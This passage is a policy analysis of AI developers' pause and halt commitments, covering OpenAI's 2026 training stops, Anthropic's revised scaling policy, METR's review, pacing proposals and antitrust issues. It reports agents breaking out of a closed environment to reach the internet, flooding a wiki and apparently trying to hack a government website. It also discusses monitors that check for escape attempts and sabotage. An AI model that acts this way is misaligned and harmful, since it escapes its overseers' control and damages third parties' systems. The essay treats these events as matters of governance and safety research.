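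The Critical threshold led OpenAI to monitor every use of Astra with tools, add security for copies of the model, and keep projects on hold until they complied. It probably also delayed the release. The threshold seems to have determined how carefully OpenAI handled Astra, while actual break-ins did more to make the company stop training.

Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for pausing but doubts that the pause shows a lasting commitment. A company has to pause when pausing is easy, or when continuing is risky, before anyone can expect it to pause when doing so would cause it serious harm. In the summer of 2026, continuing without changes would have been risky because another break-in could have led to lawsuits and new laws. Pausing would be harder if a model crossed a threshold when nothing had gone wrong and a rival was about to release something similar.

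### Triggers without conditions for resuming

OpenAI's halt clause is much clearer about when development must stop than about when it may resume. Development may continue once OpenAI has specified safeguards that "would meet a Critical standard", but the framework does not define that standard. The company could therefore satisfy the clause by writing down whatever safeguards it had and calling them the standard. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but someone who knew only the text could not have told whether it had.

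OpenAI stopped and restarted work at least four times in 2026. The first case, which OpenAI disclosed in July, concerned an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The company saw unwanted behavior that its tests had missed.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it restarted | What it said had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access to the long-running model | Before July 20 | New tests based on the behavior, a strengthened model, continued monitoring |
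| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | After two weeks | More secure research environments, wider monitoring |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Training of its most advanced models | October 23 | Software fixes, stricter network limits, no internet access |

The explanations are reasonable, but they describe what OpenAI had done rather than a level of safety it had agreed to reach. In September the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that depends on OpenAI's own confidence, which nobody else can measure.

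Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a better structure in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, a developer pauses when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and resumes only when it has reached a separate safety threshold. The second threshold is more demanding than the first. (They would also have other developers pause, which raises questions about competition.)

An example with invented figures shows why the threshold for resuming training should be stricter than the one for pausing it. Suppose Birch tests how often its model tries to get out of a closed environment, and pauses training if the rate exceeds 1 in 100 runs. Birch then changes the model and sees no attempts in 100 more runs. A model that still tried once in every 100 runs, on average, would pass that retest about 37 percent of the time, so Birch could resume training without having fixed anything.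 If Birch instead had to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 runs in a row without an attempt. How much reassurance Astra's perfect score on the test based on the July incident provides likewise depends on the number of runs, and on whether the model could detect that it was in a test.

The weakness of Alaga and Schuett's proposal is that it does not specify how safe is safe enough for each dangerous ability. No one else has done so convincingly either, except for the protection of model weights, where RAND has defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should withstand. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested requiring all leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at a series of shared thresholds. OpenAI's proposal does not specify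 where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

Not knowing what will go wrong makes it hard for developers to list in advance the repairs required before training resumes, but it is much less of an obstacle to setting conditions that describe a result. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected the logging and identity services to be the weak point, so a list of required repairs written in August would have omitted them. A rule could instead have allowed training to restart only after a team of attacking agents had failed to reach the internet for a set number of hours. That rule would have applied to every route out, including the ones nobody had thought of.

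Any such condition would also need to apply wherever the model runs, because the most dangerous work may happen inside the company. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards it used for public models would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The company had not applied them because it was relying on the closed test environment.

### Low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic argues that its models are safe rather than promising a halt. In October 2026, METR published a review of one such argument, the chapter on misaligned AI in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

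METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason a risk is low matters because capabilities are rising. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of attempting a catastrophic act in a given year, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being capable of it, and a 1 in 2 chance of getting past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. If a later model has a 1 in 10 chance of being capable of the act, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 200. To bring the risk back to 1 in 20,000, the safeguards would have to miss only 1 attempt in 200 instead of 1 in 2.

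The figures are invented, and the three chances are not really independent. A more capable model may also be better at evading safeguards, which would make the problem worse. A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities therefore goes out of date quickly. METR's review covered the models as of July, and at the current doubling time, time horizons would have grown about 2.6-fold by early December. Anthropic's next reports will need to rely much more on evidence about alignment and safeguards, which METR found to be the weakest part of the argument.

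A scaling duty should require little now of a developer that is safe because its model is weak, but it should require the developer to show that its safeguards will be ready before the model stops being weak. Otherwise the developer's published risk can stay low until just before it rises sharply.

### Who checks compliance, and what a breach costs

METR's review is unusual because the reviewers saw material that the company did not publish. Most checks on these policies are internal. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and can make decisions without the group. The board's safety committee can review those decisions, the board can reverse them, and any employee can report a suspected violation. OpenAI uses outside testers for a model only when it thinks the case warrants it and suitable testers are available.

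*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* described OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team as disbanded in July, the month of the break-in. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. An outside auditor could quickly settle the question by asking who now assesses these risks.

Outsiders were the first to report some of the incidents. In early September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on an almost abandoned German wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI then admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior. Later that month, the AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website,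 which OpenAI had not confirmed when Condon reported it. In both cases the agents left traces on other people's systems, whereas a developer that quietly exempted a training run from its own safeguards would leave none.

California's Senate Bill 53 is supposed to make companies follow their published frameworks, but how much of the Astra case it covers is unclear. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes, with its own procedures for reporting incidents, assigning responsibility and making changes, so the state might be unable to enforce the halt clause. The law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could usually amend a halt clause it found inconvenient.

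The fine is also small compared with the cost of complying. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the July break-in alone probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Suppose Birch spends $500 million a year running models that need monitoring, and monitoring adds 20 percent. Birch would save $100 million a year by not monitoring, so the state would have to prove 100 violations to cancel that out. The EU's maximum fine, which rises with turnover, is a much stronger deterrent, but the European Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its legal duties, and departing from an internal policy is only evidence of such a failure.

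A court could use the same evidence. If someone sued OpenAI over harm done by a model that it had kept developing, the halt clause would help the plaintiff argue that a careful company would have stopped. That gives a published policy some force, but it also gives developers another reason to write a vague one. It would be better if the law required developers to meet specific conditions before restarting a paused run, and required a reviewer with access to the evidence to confirm that they had. Under such a law, a reviewer would have had to examine OpenAI's remaining internet connections in August, before the largest run restarted.

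## Whether a developer's duty depends on what its competitors do

A statute can make every developer in its territory stop and fix a dangerous model, but a company's own policy binds only that company. Developers often give this as a reason not to stop alone. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards and a careless rival continues, the rival may take the lead and the public may be no safer.

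### When stopping alone reduces the risk

Suppose a third company, Cedar, has a model as capable as Birch's but takes less care with it. Each company can pause for a year or continue. The table gives invented figures for their profits and for the chance of a catastrophe, under two assumptions about how Cedar would react if Birch paused.

| | Birch's profit | Cedar's profit | Chance of catastrophe if Cedar's conduct stays the same | Chance if Cedar becomes more careless without Birch |
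|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | $4 billion | $4 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Only Birch pauses | $1 billion | $7 billion | 5% | 9% |
| Only Cedar pauses | $7 billion | $1 billion | 4% | 4% |
| Both continue | $3 billion | $3 billion | 8% | 8% |

Birch and Cedar each earn more by continuing, whatever the other does. Yet both would earn more if both paused than if both continued, because neither would have to spend so much on keeping up. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains why companies race but doesn't justify it. If Cedar would act the same either way, Birch would cut the chance of catastrophe from 8 to 5 percent by pausing alone, and its only reason to continue is the $2 billion it would lose. The fair-share argument doesn't excuse Birch either, because that argument limits duties to help people, and this is a duty not to endanger them.

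Birch has a better argument in the last column. Its pause still removes the 3 points of risk that its own model adds, but Cedar's contribution rises from 4 points to 8, perhaps because no rival is setting a higher standard or publishing safety research that Cedar can copy. A developer that pauses alone makes people less safe only if the risk from its competitors rises by more than the pause removes.

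A careful developer could make its rivals more careful, but it could also make them hurry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company improves the others. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and those companies then tend to take more interest in it. But Amodei also accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. If Birch's progress makes Cedar hurry, a pause by Birch would also reduce the risk Cedar poses.

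Birch would also have to explain why it would lose its good influence if it paused. It could stop training its next model while still selling the current one, publishing safety research and lobbying for regulation.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, hears of a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams used the case against utilitarianism, which seems to imply that George should accept. But even the utilitarian argument works only if George does the job less zealously than the other chemist would. A developer that continues competing to keep out a worse rival loses this justification if it matches that rival's pace and safeguards.

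Comparisons with rivals are also misleading when every company makes them. If five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, they add 10 points together, but each can truthfully say that most of the danger would remain without its own contribution.

An argument from marginal risk is much stronger when the dangerous ability is already freely available. In the earlier example, Birch's $500,000 filter prevented $1.8 million of expected loss a year by stopping 90 of 100 would-be poisoners. Suppose someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and 80 of those 90 people use it instead. The filter then prevents only $200,000 of expected loss a year, so Birch could reasonably drop it. The published model would not excuse Birch from putting a filter on its next, more capable model.

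### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. According to GovAI, the promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent. The second version, in 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

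On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

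Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, also gave practical reasons, which GovAI summarizes. The existing protections had taken a great deal of effort, the highest level of security was not currently possible, and sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to comply with, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

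The new version separated what Anthropic planned to do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as those it activated in 2025 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
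| Opportunities for an AI system to commit high-stakes sabotage | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit such sabotage |
| Automated research | Start ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, have AI check the logs, and publish externally reviewed risk reports | Make a strong argument that neither hostile states nor the company's own insiders could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

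Anthropic expected to meet its own recommendations in the first two rows but did not guarantee it. In the third row, which covers the most powerful models, it said only that it broadly expected to lead the industry. The gap between what Anthropic promised and what it thought necessary was therefore widest for those models.

Anthropic partly replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of publication. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic publicly grades itself against them. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic said it would try not to weaken one merely because it could not achieve it. In the other, a regular risk report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

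The risk reports also make it harder to rely on the argument from competition without disclosing it. If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is small. This rule is valuable because it stops five companies from each reporting the 2 points of risk they add without mentioning the total of 10.

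### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic also made three promises that apply only in certain competitive situations. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised | Would it delay development? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
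| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

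Neither promise to delay covers the situation Anthropic was worried about, a close race in which some competitors are careless. If four rivals have excellent safeguards and a fifth has none, the second row does not apply, so one careless company releases Anthropic from its promise to keep up with the other four.

The burden of proof is also the reverse of the one Anthropic uses for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic adds safeguards when it cannot tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but it has no duty to delay when it cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Companies rarely know much about one another's security, so Anthropic will usually be uncertain about its competitors.

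GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the revision. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Some people had already lost trust in Anthropic, which had let them believe the promise was firmer than it was.

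They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. And if only regulation can solve a collective problem, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that the company should campaign harder for regulation.

GovAI nevertheless became more positive on closer study, because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and no other frontier developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. GovAI compared three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and add other measures. GovAI preferred the third because it thought being honest about constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow.

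Honesty is a good reason to withdraw an open-ended promise, but Anthropic had a fourth option, which was to promise a pause with a time limit. It could have promised to hold back any model that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards for, say, two months, whatever its rivals did. A company that did this would lose some of its lead but remain competitive. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for four weeks in the autumn of 2026 and still had one of the strongest public models at the end of November.

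### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires the full set of safeguards by default, but lets the company reduce them if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

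OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof in a better place than Anthropic's. OpenAI needs evidence that a rival is being careless before it can do less, so its duty remains in full if it cannot find out what its rivals are doing. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has evidence that its rivals are being careful, so they do not apply when it lacks that evidence.

The condition that a developer stay more protective than the other developer is weak by itself. On an invented scale from 0 to 100, a company whose safeguards score 80 could drop to 41 after a rival released a model at 40, and to 21 after someone else released one at 20. Most of the protection comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. If applied strictly, that condition would allow a company to weaken its safeguards only in cases like the one with the published weights, where most of the people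 a filter stops have an equally good alternative.

The clause also partly undoes OpenAI's choice of a fixed baseline, because a rival's release can reduce the safeguards that a High model needs, even though it cannot stop the model from counting as High.

### The White House accord and the Senate

If every developer had the same duty, none would need an exception for careless rivals. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

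- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei said it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

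Outside audits could supply the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's promises require. But under the accord, the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals may never see the results. The accord also leaves the companies' incentives largely unchanged. In the example with Birch and Cedar, a penalty for continuing would have to exceed $3 billion to make pausing more profitable whatever the other company did. Even the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would exceed that amount only for a company with a turnover above $100 billion.

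On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner sought unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, but Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Earlier that month, Senator John Kennedy had also failed to advance an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). A single senator can defeat such a request, so neither failure shows how many senators would have voted for the bills.

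In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bipartisan bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Negotiations had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

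A federal duty of care would do much to solve the problem among American companies, because none could gain by taking less care than the law required. Overriding state laws would be reasonable only if the federal rule were strong, since California's law at least requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them.

### Slowing down without stopping

Two months after the accord, Amodei proposed federal legislation with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development generally. These last two limits would apply even if each model passed its tests.

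Anthropic took some steps at once. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones. At the current doubling time, time horizons grow by about 9 percent in 14 days, so the wait slows Anthropic only slightly but gives it two weeks to notice a problem before the model influences its successors.

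In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as does all of its competitors' work. If the estimate is right, a company that delays alone can gain time to secure its own model, but a general slowdown requires several companies to act together.

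Developers would also need a way to check on one another. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record what all its chips are doing and sort the work into research that makes models more capable and everything else. The company would then publish each category's share of its computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. In their example, pacing reduces capabilities research from 66 percent of a company's computing power to 20 percent. More than half then goes to serving customers, so a company could slow its research and still earn money from its chips.

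A company could cheat by mislabeling research or by running it on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think that further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. One such measure is to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not advance capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing power they use. If a tenth of that computing power went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96 percent of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent. Reviewers would also have to recognize the project as capabilities research.

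### Limiting capability itself

All these proposals allow a model of any capability, as long as the safeguards are good enough and progress is not too fast. Another view is that no safeguards are enough beyond some level of capability, so the limit should apply to capability itself.

OpenAI's leaders have adopted a version of this view. In September 2026, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also accepted that focusing more on safety would have drawbacks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence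 (AI that far surpasses human abilities) becomes relative to people.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reason for shared limits, which is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A board of directors that cannot follow any of its chief executive's reasoning is in a similar position. It may get excellent results, but it cannot tell whether it should overrule a decision.

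OpenAI's limits on capability would rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, but if good safeguards are enough to raise the limit, the limit adds little to the ordinary duty to have safeguards. It would add more if developers also had to show that people could still understand and correct the system, or if a public body had to agree to each increase.

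Advocates of a halt want a fixed stopping point. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and that only an international ban with close monitoring of advanced chips would stop anyone from building one. On this view, Birch gains nothing by building the model before Cedar, even if Birch is more careful, because either company would lose control of it.

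Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the safeguards are to work. A careful company has a strong case for staying ahead if its safeguards have a 99 percent chance of working, but if the chance is 5 percent, staying ahead mostly determines who causes the disaster.

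### Where to put the limit and who would enforce it

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI favors perplexity as a shared measure, but a perplexity score cannot show how much more capable than people a model should become.

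OpenAI has a more promising idea, that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. An independent team could test this by, for example, secretly instructing a model to sabotage 1,000 tasks. Training would have to stop if human overseers and their tools missed more than 10 of the sabotaged tasks. The number 10 would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but everyone could prepare for it.

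The lack of an enforcer matters more, because companies under an unenforced limit still face the incentives in the first table. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it argues for shared rules partly to protect cautious companies. It could still set a limit for its own models now, with a clause lifting the limit if rivals passed the same level, which would give the industry a specific number to debate.

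Foreign rivals limit how long a country can slow down alone. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and halve their pace while a foreign rival maintains its own. The rival catches up in a year, or in six months if the Americans stop completely. Catching up would probably take longer in practice, because followers learn from leaders through distillation and published research, so a slower leader also slows them down. A lead of several months is therefore enough for delays like Anthropic's, but a years-long halt would need China's agreement and a way to verify it. Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, and the United States would have to give up its lead.

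A limit would also postpone benefits. Suppose more capable AI would lead to medicines that save a million lives a year. A six-week delay would then result in about 115,000 more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that by more than about 1 in 70,000. A ten-year halt would result in 10 million more deaths and would have to reduce the chance by more than 1 in 800. People who think the danger is at all serious should find the short delay easy to accept, but the case for a long halt depends much more on how large they think the danger is. In both cases, researchers could still use existing models to find medicines, so the additional deaths would be fewer than these estimates.

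### Antitrust law

It may be illegal for companies to agree to slow down together. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products looks like one. Good intentions are not much of a defense. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an association had barred its members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer, saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

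On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

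The subscribers will probably need more than similar public statements to show an agreement, because the law distinguishes an agreement from companies reaching the same view separately. Each company may decide on its own to delay a model, as Anthropic did in November, and competitors may jointly ask the government to regulate them. The riskiest course is a private deal about when to train or release models. Shared methods for testing models or reporting incidents are easier to defend because they leave each company free to compete.

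Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as an obstacle to their scheme for coordinated pausing. They considered four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or submit their models to a single auditor and agree to pause if any model failed. The law could also require them to pause. An agreement among the developers carries the most legal risk, and using a common auditor would not remove that risk. A federal requirement would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law.

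Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts the business group consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have reason to be wary, because companies allowed to agree to delay their products could also use the agreement to keep prices high or new competitors out. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports. An agreement to stop training at a given capability would be much safer legally if a statute authorized it, and the statute could also bind companies that refused to sign.
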